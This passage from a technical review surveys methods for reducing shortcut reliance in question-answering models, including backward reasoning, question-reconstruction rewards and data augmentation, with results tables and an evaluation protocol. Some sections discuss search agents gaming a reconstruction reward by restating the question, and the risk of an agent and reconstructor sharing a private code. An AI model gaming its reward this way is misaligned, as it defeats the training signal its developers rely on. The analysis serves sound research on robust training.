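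A single dataset accounts for much of this last gain for each student. With Mistral, RevThink scored 70.40 on Date Understanding, compared with 49.12 for the second forward solution. Without that dataset, its average lead falls from 5.7 to 3.5 points. With Gemma, the dataset is TabMWP, a set of questions about tables, and the lead falls from 4.5 to 2.5 points without it. Reversing a date question produces another ordinary date question. For example, "what is the date today?" becomes "what is the date yesterday?" RevThink may therefore have given the student extra practice on the kind of question being tested. But the baseline with new questions also provided extra practice and scored only 47.21 on Date Understanding, so reversal itself probably helped.

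The ablations support this. Adding only the backward-question loss to forward reasoning improved the student, and adding the backward-reasoning loss as well improved it further. Training only on answering backward questions gave the worst results, sometimes below those of the untrained student. Skipping the teacher's consistency check lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by about 1 point on two other datasets. Differences this small are hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues report 70.97 for RevThink on StrategyQA in their main results but 73.36 when they compare ways of combining the losses.

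Chen and colleagues used the other four datasets to test transfer. For example, they trained a student on StrategyQA and tested it on BoolQ, another set of yes-or-no questions.

| Training | BoolQ | OpenbookQA | e-SNLI | GSM8K-Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.18 | 70.20 | 52.27 | 17.37 |
| Teacher's forward reasoning | 60.82 | 75.40 | 56.62 | 27.54 |
| A second forward solution | 61.74 | 76.40 | 55.54 | 28.96 |
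| RevThink | 63.85 | 79.60 | 61.97 | 32.05 |

RevThink leads the next-best method by 2.1 to 5.4 points. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of better understanding and less overfitting, but none of the tests measures reliance on a known artifact. The closest is GSM8K-Reversal, which swaps the answer in GSM8K's word problems with one of the given numbers, so a student model that had memorised typical solutions should do badly.

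RevThink has an advantage on this test because it trains on swaps of the same kind, but its score drops no less than that of the student trained only on forward reasoning. If these scores are for Mistral, as seems likely, RevThink fell from 60.88 on GSM8K to 32.05 on the reversed problems, a drop of 28.8 points. The forward-only student fell from 56.16 to 27.54, a drop of 28.6. RevThink raised both scores by nearly the same amount (4.7 and 4.5 points).

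### Reverse thinking in two stages

RevThink's students reason only forward after training. In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to choose between forward and backward reasoning for each problem. They argue that RevThink can only regularise reasoning the student can already do, and that its filter may remove the hard examples that matter most for generalisation.

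The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote three kinds of backward questions. The first swaps a known and an unknown quantity, as in the apples problem. The second states an intermediate result and asks what conditions lead to it, and the third presents a faulty solution and asks for the error. The models trained on easier mathematics problems first and then on harder ones, with some forward examples mixed in to preserve their ability to reason forward.

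The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Rewards were higher for correct answers, short correct solutions and reasoning in the direction that a separate classifier recommended. The table gives average accuracy on four test sets.

| Model | Before | After both stages of fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
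|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 64.6 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.9 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7 | 82.0 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8 | 86.0 | 87.9 |

(The paper gives 87.4 as the starting average of the 14B model, but its four scores average 86.8.)

Fine-tuning on backward questions helped the smallest model and slightly harmed the two largest, which improved only after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have helped for reasons unrelated to backward reasoning. It contributed to a 37.5% cut in the length of the 8B model's responses, and shorter responses are less likely to hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Liu and colleagues didn't apply the same reinforcement learning to a model fine-tuned only on forward reasoning, which would have separated the two effects.

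One of the four test sets consists of 300 backward questions of the same three kinds used in training. Excluding this set reduces the 8B model's gain from 2.0 to 1.6 points. The models learned to choose between forward and backward reasoning. The 14B model reasoned backward on 79% of the backward questions but only 12% of GSM8K.

### Question reconstruction as a reward

Reinforcement learning for question answering normally needs the right answer to compute the reward. If the reward could instead come from reconstructing the question, developers could train on questions that nobody has answered. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with search agents, which are language models that query a search engine, read the results and then answer.

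Their example asks for the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. A good agent finds the architect, Adrian Smith, then his birthplace, Chicago, and then its population. An agent that looks up the tower's structural engineer instead ends up in Fulton, Missouri, and anyone reading its searches would guess a different question. The method turns this into a reward:

1. The agent makes five attempts at a question.
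2. A program removes the final answer from the record of each attempt and replaces names in the agent's queries with tags such as "location". It leaves the search results unchanged.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights stay fixed, tries to write the original question from this record.
4. Another model turns the original and reconstructed questions into vectors. Their cosine similarity is the reward.
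5. Training makes the attempts that scored above the average for that question more likely.

An and colleagues derive this from the mutual information between the question and the record of the search, which is the same kind of quantity as I(*q*; *z*). They trained three models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and measured average accuracy on seven datasets.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
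|---|---|---|---|
| No training, prompted to search | 0.486 | 0.364 | 0.607 |
| Right answers (Search-R1) | 0.601 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| A language model applying written criteria | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.624 |
| Question reconstruction | 0.606 | 0.636 | 0.662 |

Question reconstruction worked about as well as a reward based on right answers, even though it never uses them. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, it trailed Search-R1 with all three models, by 5 points with the 7B model. Its lead over the written criteria with the 32B model is doubtful because it depends entirely on TriviaQA, where the model trained with written criteria scored 0.556, down from 0.881 before training. On the other six datasets, the written criteria averaged 0.636 and question reconstruction 0.623.

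An agent that finds the right passages gets the same reward whether or not it answers correctly. The good results therefore suggest that finding evidence was the main difficulty for these agents. They don't show that the agents stopped using shortcuts, because An and colleagues didn't test the agents on misleading passages.

### Restating the question to earn the reward

Without the second step, an agent could earn the reward through leakage, by copying the question into a query or the final answer. An and colleagues call copying a degenerate solution. To see how much their precautions help, they trained the 7B model with four versions of the record.

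| What the reconstructor reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Search results, full queries and final answer | 0.561 |
| Search results and full queries | 0.545 |
| Search results only | 0.584 |
| Search results and queries with names masked | 0.606 |

Masking the names in the queries raised accuracy by 6.1 points over using full queries, which is good evidence that the full queries weakened the reward. Removing the final answer while keeping the full queries lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because the question had already leaked through the queries or because training runs differ by chance. An and colleagues don't report how often the agents copied the question.

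Even with masking, the agent can still restate the question in its search query. In one of their examples, the agent's first query is "Which pianist born in 1954 composed Wenji", which is the entire question, and masking hides only "Wenji". The search returned a different musician, Liu Wenjin, and the attempt earned a low reward. In another example, the question asked which of two scientists lived longer, and the agent again searched for the whole question. Masking hid the two names, but the search results contained both, and the attempt earned a high reward.

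The results in that second case also gave the scientists' dates, so the reward was deserved. But the reconstructor needed only the names to complete the question, so it could have written the same question from results that left out the dates. The only safeguard is an instruction in the reconstructor's prompt to output "N/A" when the search results don't support the query. The method therefore depends on how strictly Gemini follows this instruction, which An and colleagues don't measure. As in the ART retriever, the reconstructor's weights are fixed, so Gemini can't learn a private code with the agent.

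Methods that compare reconstructed questions at test time could have the same weakness. *CCQA* (2025) describes one such method for small language models, in which the model writes several solutions, generates a question from each and keeps the solution whose question is most similar to the original. A solution that restates the problem would have an advantage, as with the backward model of Yin and colleagues.

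### Hiding one number instead of the whole question

Passing on only the final answer would remove most opportunities to restate the question, but it would also make the question impossible to reconstruct. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) points out that "8" is the answer to infinitely many questions. The method therefore hides one number in the question and supplies the rest along with the model's answer. In the apples problem, it could hide John's 3 apples. Given a total of 5 and Emma's 2 apples, the model can recover the 3 and earn the reward. A wrong total of 6 would lead to 4 and earn nothing.

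One example gives the radii of two circles associated with a triangle, 13 and 6, and asks for the product of two sides. When one radius was hidden and the model worked backward from the correct answer, 468, it recovered the radius in 69.1% of attempts. It never recovered the radius when it started from either of two wrong answers, 108 and 312.

Some numbers make poor tests, for instance because several answers lead back to the same value. She and colleagues therefore sample many answers to each question and hide a number only if exactly one of those answers lets the model recover it. Training without this filter lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points for a 1.5B model and 5.4 points for a 4B model.

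With the filter, the method raised the average scores of four models on four sets of competition problems by 5.4 to 7.3 points. For Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 67.9% to 74.4%. In a separate run, a model trained with this reward reached about 35% accuracy after 600 steps, nearly matching one trained with the right answers.

Restating the question gains nothing here, because the reconstructor already has everything except the hidden number. But a model can still earn the reward if it makes the same mistake in both directions. For example, it might wrongly subtract Emma's 2 apples from John's 3 and answer 1, then add 2 to 1 and recover John's 3. The filter would discard this test if the sampled answers included both 5 and 1 and both led back to 3. It would keep the test if every sampled answer came from the same mistake, so shortcuts that the model applies consistently are the hardest for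 this reward to correct.

Training can also make a model worse at noticing its own errors. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer some responses over others. When checking its answers backward, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors before training, 44.7% after training on forward reasoning alone, and 46.3% after training on backward reasoning alone. Backward training did little to preserve error detection, although the trained models were more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to detect.

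## Changing the training data instead

Most of the methods so far change the loss and keep the dataset as it is. But the artifacts are in the dataset, so a developer can also add or alter examples until the shortcut stops working during training. The answering model stays the same and needs no extra computation at test time.

### Generated questions as extra training data

The simplest way to get more examples is to have a question generator write them and train an ordinary answering model on the result. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, tested whether this makes models rely less on word overlap. They measure overlap as the share of a question's words that also occur in the passage.

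One SQuAD passage describes the iPod as a respected entertainment device that has also been accepted as a business device. A crowdworker asked in what arena, aside from recreation, iPods had been used. Only 4 of the question's 14 words are in the passage, and BERT wrongly answered "entertainment". Given the right answer, "business", a generator wrote "The iPod has been accepted as what kind of device?", and 7 of that question's 11 words are in the passage.

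All four generators in the study produced questions that overlapped with the passages even more than the SQuAD questions they were trained on did. Shinoda and colleagues attribute this partly to the generators' copying mechanisms and partly to the usual practice of scoring generated questions by their similarity to SQuAD's own, which rewards copying.

They trained BERT-base on 432,000 to 1.2 million generated questions and then on SQuAD. The table gives exact-match scores, and "low" means an overlap of at most 30%.

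| Extra training data | Development, low | Development, high | Test, low | Test, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.31 | 80.74 | 70.88 | 73.22 |
| HarvestingQG | 70.25 | 80.06 | 69.28 | 73.15 |
| SemanticQG | 70.45 | 81.70 | 71.68 | 74.39 |
| InfoHCVAE | 72.05 | 81.79 | 73.47 | 73.50 |
| VQAG | 73.29 | 81.88 | 71.60 | 73.79 |
| Synonym replacement | 73.50 | 80.34 | 73.60 | 73.08 |

The expected harm is clearest with SemanticQG on the development set, where the score rose about 1 point on high-overlap questions and fell 1.9 on low-overlap ones. The overall scores imply that the development set has only about 500 low-overlap questions, so that loss amounts to about nine questions. Three of the four generators lowered the low-overlap score on the development set, but only one did on the test set. With the larger BERT, all four generators lowered the test score on both low- and high-overlap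 questions, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

The last row shows the remedy that Shinoda and colleagues propose. A program replaces the words that each training question shares with the passage, except for common function words, with random synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. It keeps the new question if the overlap has fallen. This yielded about 70,000 questions, which they mixed with the originals. On the test set, BERT-base gained 2.7 points on low-overlap questions, with almost no change overall. The larger BERT gained only 0.5 points on low-overlap questions and lost 1.4 on high-overlap ones. The synonyms are also crude. For example, "How many documents remain classified?" became "How many text file remain classified?"

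A backward objective does not add generated questions to the training set, so it can't amplify the artifact in quite this way. But it trains a generator on the same questions, and copying lowers the generator's loss as it did here. SemanticQG's questions matched the crowdworkers' much less well when the overlap was low. A system that relies on question likelihood may therefore be weakest on the questions where word matching fails. Copying would help less if the generator were also trained on the synonym questions, but the generator would then also have to learn to predict "text file".

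Newer generators can follow an instruction to avoid the source's wording. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) gives such an instruction when generating search queries to train a retriever. On three of its four tasks, the generated queries overlapped with their source documents about as much as the benchmark's own queries did, but on the fourth they overlapped considerably more. Developers therefore still need to measure the overlap.

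### Training on altered passages

Jia and Liang's and Jiang and Bansal's altered passages can also serve as training data. Jiang and Bansal added 40% of their altered HotpotQA training examples to the regular training set and retrained their four networks. These are exact match scores:

| Model | Ordinary | Adversarial | Drop | Drop before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 41.55 | 37.65 | 3.90 | 15.65 |
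| One-hop, with supporting sentences | 45.12 | 44.65 | 0.47 | 9.12 |
| Two-hop, with bridge entity | 45.71 | 40.72 | 4.99 | 12.97 |
| Two-hop, with bridge entity and supporting sentences | 47.08 | 46.87 | 0.21 | 14.11 |

These reductions are far larger than the 1.8 points of F1 that Li and colleagues obtained by generating sub-questions, although the networks and the metric differ. Labels for supporting sentences hadn't made the two-hop network more robust on ordinary data, but combined with altered passages they nearly eliminated its drop. Perhaps the network could do well in training without connecting its predicted evidence to its answer until the data made the shortcut unreliable. If so, a backward objective might also work better on altered passages than it did on the originals.

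This experiment's weakness is that the same program wrote the training and test distractors. In one example, it changes a company's headquarters from Mumbai to Delhi but leaves the state as Maharashtra, which does not contain Delhi. A model could learn to reject passages with such mismatches without following the chain of facts. Jiang and Bansal checked one such cue, the copies' unfamiliar titles, and found no sign that their models used it. Doubling the number of copies lowered the scores by 1.2 to 3.5 points, so the protection extends to a somewhat harder version of the same attack. Adding distractors can't help with questions that a single passage answers, because no distractor can make the second passage necessary without contradicting the right answer.

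### Questions written to fool a model

Altered passages target a shortcut that researchers already know about. When they don't know which shortcuts a model uses, they can pay people to write questions that it gets wrong. The AdversarialQA dataset contains such questions about SQuAD passages, written against three different models, including 30,000 for training. Collecting these questions is expensive, so Bartolo and colleagues trained a generator to imitate them (*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, 2021).

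Their system picks spans that could be answers, and BART, a pretrained language model, writes a question for each. Six question-answering models then answer each question. If at least five give the intended answer, the system keeps the question unchanged. Otherwise, if at least two agree, their answer replaces the intended one, and if none agree, the system discards the question.

Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 314,811 of these questions and then on the human-written data. Compared with training on the human-written data alone, F1 rose from 73.9 to 76.0, from 64.8 to 68.3 and from 53.1 to 58.0 on the three parts of AdversarialQA. Scores also improved on nine of twelve other question-answering datasets. In a randomised trial, crowdworkers fooled the new model with 8.8% of their questions, compared with 17.6% for the model trained without synthetic data. This result is the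 most convincing because the crowdworkers were free to look for new weaknesses. However, adding 1.5 million questions about other Wikipedia passages raised the new model's rate to 12.3%.

Most of the quality came from the six answering models. Before any filtering, a model trained only on 87,598 synthetic questions scored 21.2 F1 points lower on the middle part of AdversarialQA than one trained on human-written questions. Relabelling and a larger set of questions reduced the gap to 6.6 points. Bartolo and colleagues also tried filtering by the probability that the generator gave its own question, a form of question likelihood, though a generator can be confident about a question whose answer is wrong. The best threshold they found removed only 5 of 566,730 questions, so stricter ones apparently didn't help.

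Adversarial questions have drawbacks that these results may not show. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied set of datasets from other domains. The outcome may depend on how long collection continues. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) followed 20 rounds of collection and found that ordinary examples helped more at first but adversarial ones helped more in the long run, especially when the researchers updated the model after each round. A developer with a budget for one small round should probably not spend all of it on adversarial questions.

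### Taking the evidence away

None of these changes directly trains the model to require support for an answer. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) use the term "disconnected reasoning" for cases in which a model doesn't use one supporting fact to select and use another. They also trained models to recognise whether a pair of passages is sufficient, which requires labels for the supporting passages. In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) do something similar for sentences, without evidence labels.

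Their example asks which country got independence when World War II ended. A model that sees only "Korea got independence in 1945" will answer "Korea", because that is the only country mentioned, even though nothing in the text gives the year the war ended. The training method creates examples with and without the missing support:

1. For incomplete evidence, a program keeps the sentence containing the answer and deletes the rest, sometimes adding irrelevant passages. It also pairs one supporting passage with an irrelevant one.
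2. For complete evidence, it starts from the answer sentence and adds up to five others. At each step it chooses the sentence that most raises the model's confidence in the right answer when present and most lowers it when absent.
3. The model learns to answer from the complete evidence and to avoid confident answers from the incomplete evidence.

The sentences chosen in the second step included 87% of those that HotpotQA's annotators had marked, though 39% of the chosen sentences were unnecessary.

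For the third step, Lee and colleagues added a second output component that learns the shortcut by answering from incomplete evidence, and trained the main component to disagree with it on those examples. The more obvious penalty would push the model's probabilities towards a uniform distribution when evidence is missing, but they worried that this would also make the model unsure when the evidence is complete.

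This training discourages the shortcut more directly than a backward objective does. Suppose someone removes the passage about the VCU Rams. Lee and colleagues' training then penalises the model for answering "1838" confidently, which discourages it from relying on the word "founded". With a question generator, the removal would only make the words about basketball harder to predict, and the answering component could still rely on "founded".

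This training also avoids saturation, because the penalty grows as the shortcut works better. If the answer could be any of 100 words and a shortcut gives one of them a probability of 0.99, with the rest spread evenly, the answer loss is almost zero. But the simple penalty, which measures the distance from a uniform distribution, is about 4.5 nats when the evidence is missing.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA and on a challenge set of 1,653 questions that a baseline reading single passages had failed to answer. They also removed parts of the method (F1 scores):

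| Version | All questions | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.21 | 44.57 |
| Simple penalty instead of the second component | 69.64 | 42.54 |
| No complete-evidence examples | 68.51 | 40.78 |
| No complete- or incomplete-evidence examples | 66.42 | 40.75 |

Penalising confidence without training on complete evidence added 2.1 points on all questions but only 0.03 on the challenge set. Nearly all of the challenge-set gain appeared once complete-evidence examples were added. The table doesn't include a model trained on those examples without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty helps at all on the harder questions. The challenge set is also an imperfect measure of shortcuts, since a baseline can fail on a question simply because the question is difficult.

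A different comparison is better evidence that the model stopped answering without support. Given only single passages, Lee and colleagues' model scored 32.61 F1, compared with 68.65 for the baseline. Given pairs of passages, their model scored 68.08 and the baseline 62.01.

Some of the "incomplete" labels must be wrong, however, because Min and colleagues found that many bridge questions need only one passage. The method penalises justified answers to those questions. A model might also recognise incomplete evidence by a superficial cue, such as two passages on unrelated topics.

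Sensitivity to missing information doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022), the group that studied generated questions trained models to be unsure when a program had deleted the question, deleted function words, or shuffled words or sentences. Accuracy on ordinary test data held up, but RoBERTa's F1 fell from 62.6 to 61.9 on AddSent and from 61.8 to 25.3 on Natural Questions. Training on deleted questions alone didn't help with AddSent either. Backward objectives may have the same problem, since a model can depend heavily on the question and still choose the sentence that repeats most of its words. Lee and colleagues' incomplete passages are at least the kind of text a search system might return, while shuffled sentences rarely occur in practice.

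Developers can train a language model to decline to answer when the context lacks enough evidence. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on four versions of the context for each question, from unsupported to more than sufficient. On held-out questions without enough evidence, the model gave unsupported answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 77.8% after training only on sufficient contexts. But F1 on ordinary questions fell from 0.660 to 0.584, and the model declined 23.4% of the questions it should have answered. A simpler method that also trained on insufficient contexts did about as well (10.1% unsupported answers and an F1 of 0.590), so the contexts seem to matter more than the specially designed loss. Sato and colleagues tested only one small model, with one training run.

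### Which shortcuts models learn first

The number of counterexamples a dataset needs depends on the shortcut. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions where three shortcuts all worked: choosing an answer from the first sentence, from the sentence most similar to the question, or by its type. They tested the models on questions where only one of the three worked. Scores were highest when the answer was in the first sentence, and they rose sharply within the first few hundred training steps. The models had learned a mixture of shortcuts but relied most on the answer's position.

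Shinoda and colleagues measured how easy each shortcut is to learn by training a model on growing portions of a dataset and adding up the bits it needed to encode the answers in the portion that followed each one. An easy shortcut soon makes the answers predictable, so the total is low. On Natural Questions, BERT needed 6.3 kilobits when only the position shortcut worked, and about 12 kilobits when only word matching or only type matching did. The differences were smaller on SQuAD, where word matching was the easiest shortcut for RoBERTa to learn.

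They then varied the share of counterexamples in small training sets of 4,000 or 5,000 questions to find the share at which BERT did equally well with and without the shortcut.

| Task | Shortcut | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Answer in the first sentence | 70% |
| Multiple choice | A word that is common in right options | 80% |
| Multiple choice | Option with the most word overlap | 90% |
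| Extractive | Word matching, type matching | Gap remained at almost every share |

The shortcuts that models learn most readily were thus the easiest to offset, but even these required more than a few counterexamples. Word and type matching, which a backward objective is meant to discourage, were the hardest to offset. These results are consistent with Tu and colleagues' finding that a few hundred counterexamples raised accuracy, because reducing a gap takes fewer counterexamples than closing it. Equal scores may also be too strict a target, since a question that nearly copies a sentence is easier for a careful reader too, and some of the remaining gap may not come from a shortcut.

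### Choosing between data and loss

No experiment described here compares changing the training data with adding a backward objective on the same model, so the following guide is a judgement based on separate results.

| Artifact | Evidence labels | First choice | Role of a backward objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Altered distractors, with a loss for predicting the evidence | Add it only if a robustness drop remains |
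| Known | No | Counterexamples aimed at the artifact | Little reason to expect more from it |
| Unknown | Yes | Examples with evidence removed | Use both, with question likelihood selecting the passages |
| Unknown | No | Adversarial questions, or Lee and colleagues' method | Use a fixed language model to score the evidence |

If the artifact is known, changing the data is usually the better choice, because the developer can make the shortcut fail and check that it does. Someone who can't retrain the model can edit its inputs instead. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to rewrite each text with every possible value of the misleading feature, such as the gender of the person in a biography, and averages the predictions. In text classification, this often worked nearly as well as fine-tuning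 on balanced data. In question answering, a developer could do the same for a position shortcut by reordering sentences, but word overlap would be harder to edit without changing the meaning.

A backward objective is more attractive when the artifact is unknown, because it doesn't require a list of shortcuts. If evidence labels are available, a developer can train a passage selector as Dua and colleagues did and include altered passages among the negatives. Without labels, a fixed language model can score each passage by how likely it makes the question, as in ART, although word overlap will still influence the scores. In either case, the answering model should also train on examples with missing evidence, because selecting the right passages doesn't ensure that the model uses them.

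## How to test whether reliance on artifacts has fallen

Most of the gains described so far have more than one possible cause, and the experiments lacked the comparisons needed to tell which is responsible. The five steps below supply those comparisons, roughly in order of increasing effort, so a developer can stop early if a method fails.

### Step 1: Report the score and the drop together

Suppose a developer tests three models on ordinary questions and on questions where a known shortcut fails. The scores are invented.

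| Model | Ordinary | Shortcut fails | Robustness drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 86 | 66 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 10 |

Model B beats the baseline by 6 points where the shortcut fails, but it also gains 6 points on ordinary questions, so it is better overall and shows no sign of relying less on the shortcut. Model C's score drops half as much as the baseline's, but it is no higher than the baseline's where the shortcut fails. C may have stopped using the shortcut without learning anything to replace it. A convincing result would combine a higher score where the shortcut fails with a smaller drop, such as about 80 on ordinary questions and 68 where the shortcut fails.

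A developer can also get these two scores without altering any passages. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) split SQuAD's ordinary validation questions by whether a shortcut would work on them. For one shortcut, a program counts the words between the answer and the nearest question word in the passage, then groups the questions by whether the count exceeds a threshold. The difference in a model's exact match between the two groups measures its reliance on the shortcut. Because the questions where the shortcut fails might be harder in themselves, they measured the same gap for SQuAD's human annotators. The human gap was considerable for only one of seven features, the length of the answer.

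Scores on other datasets are a poor measure of whether a model relies less on artifacts. When Mikula and colleagues trained BERT to be less confident on examples where the word-distance shortcut works, its F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points, but the gap between its scores on examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails also grew, by 1.1 points. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranked models trained on SQuAD by their scores on five other datasets and by their reliance on five shortcuts. It compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was about 0.8 for TriviaQA but only 0.09 for Natural Questions, compared with 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation set. One reason is that datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on TriviaQA relied on SQuAD's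 shortcuts almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD.

### Step 2: Change the evidence and the question

A small drop on one test set doesn't show that the model now answers from the evidence, because it may have switched to another shortcut. The second step is to change one part of the input at a time, without retraining. The table uses the question about the VCU Rams' university.

| Change to the input | Expected if the model uses its evidence | Expected if the word "founded" is enough |
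|---|---|---|
| Remove the team's passage | Declines, or is less sure of "1838" | Still sure of "1838" |
| Replace the university's passage with one that repeats the question's words | Declines, or is unsure | Confidently gives the false date |
| Delete "VCU Rams" from the question | Declines, or is less sure | Still sure of "1838" |
| Remove an irrelevant passage, or a few function words | Same answer | Same answer |

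The last row is a control, because any change to the input can affect a model's output. Many extractive models can't decline to answer, so the developer should compare the probability these models give the answer before and after each change. The first test should exclude questions that a single passage answers, since a careful reader would still be sure of those.

Removing evidence from a passage is an uninformative test if it also removes the answer. In *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021) deleted passage words in order of their importance to the model until its answer changed. BERT's answers on SQuAD changed after they had deleted only 7.2% of the words on average. On a sample of questions, people had also marked 94.9% of the deleted words as important, but the figure fell to 22.8% when the researchers excluded the answer itself.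 BERT's answer often changed simply because the correct answer had been deleted. A developer should therefore keep the answer in the passage and remove the text that connects it to the question.

Deleting words can also push a language model towards one answer regardless of the input. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all nouns from MultiNLI's sentence pairs and calculated how much of each model's above-chance performance remained:

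R = 100 × (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

By raw accuracy, the share that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept (R) was only 22%, but the model gave the same label to 87% of the pairs. Subtracting each label's average score before choosing the highest raised R to 49%. The same correction would suit yes-or-no questions.

A stricter test of whether a model uses the question is to change the question's meaning. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals and left the passages unchanged. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer to 40% of the rewritten questions, and DeepSeek-V3 to 13%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to memorised answers, but a model that matches keywords to the passage would make the same mistake.

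Testing models on incomplete inputs can show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a given model uses it. Ho and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained models on such inputs. On one task of the bAbI dataset, a model that saw only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for the best standard model. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a newer version for multiple-choice tests. Three strong language models see only the options, and a majority vote decides whether an item contains a shortcut.

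### Step 3: Measure how much the evidence helps the generator

A model can pass the second step for reasons unrelated to question generation, so the third step is to test the generator itself. The developer compares the log-probability the generator assigns to the question when given the right evidence, no evidence, and a distractor that repeats the question's words. This requires keeping the generator after training, even if it served only as an auxiliary loss.

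In the earlier invented example, the right passages reduced the number of bits needed to encode the question by 18, only 3 more than the distractor did. If the question is no more probable with the right evidence than with none, the decoder is ignoring the evidence or the question is leaking to it. If the right passages and the distractor make the question much more probable by the same amount, that suggests the generator only reuses words.

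A generator that was never trained on empty passages may do badly without a passage for that reason alone, which would exaggerate how much the passage helps. A second generator trained from the start without passages is a fairer baseline.

Differences in bits are easier to compare across questions than differences in perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per word. Fang and colleagues calculate a similar quantity by subtracting the question's perplexity with a passage from its perplexity without one. For a 12-word question, going from 40 bits to 22 lowers perplexity by 6.5, but going from 58 bits to 40 lowers it by 18.4, although the passage reduces the total by 18 bits in both cases. They also interpret a large difference as a sign that a rewritten passage contradicts what the model has memorized, but it shows only that the passage makes the question easier to predict.

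### Step 4: Run controls for the extra training

An experiment on questions about images shows why controls matter. Two published methods, HINT and SCR, trained a model to base its answers on the parts of the image that people marked as relevant. Accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the usual answers differ between training and test. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with irrelevant regions and with random ones.

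| Training signal | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Regions people marked as relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changed at every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The marked regions made no measurable difference. Training with a loss that pushed all answer scores towards zero, applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, gave 48.9% accuracy. Because accuracy on the training data fell by 6 to 14 points, Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra losses worked by weakening the model's bias towards answers that were common in training.

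Question generation could help in a similarly unspecific way, so a developer should train the same model with these alternatives:

| Control | What it rules out if the full method does better |
|---|---|
| Generate a random passage sentence of about the question's length | Benefits of any extra loss, or of practice at copying |
| Generate a question that belongs to another passage | Benefits of learning what questions look like, or of a noisy loss |
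| Generate a different question about the same passage | Benefits of learning the passage's topic words |
| Predict the extra labels directly, without generating a question | Benefits of the labels themselves |

The first three should use the same decoder, loss weight and number of training steps as the full method. The third needs a dataset with several questions per paragraph, such as SQuAD. The last applies to methods that use extra labels, such as Li and colleagues' sub-questions. If a mismatched question reduces the drop as much as the right one, the method may still be useful, but not because the model learned to regenerate its question.

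Another check is to train with several loss weights and see whether the effect grows with the weight, as Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) recommend for regularisers in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*.

### Step 5: Use several seeds, ordinary validation data and more than one artifact

If scores vary independently between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two models' drops has a standard error of 2 points with one run per model, because it combines four scores. With five runs per model, the standard error falls to 2/√5, or about 0.9 points. A reduction of 1.8 points, like the one Li and colleagues found, would be less than one standard error with one run and about two with five.

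Tuning on the test set where the shortcut fails can by itself raise a model's score. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and Teney and colleagues found that most researchers had used its test set to choose their models. They wrote a program that ignores the image and picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It got 83.3% of yes-or-no questions right, more than any published method they compared, while a standard trained model got 43.0%.

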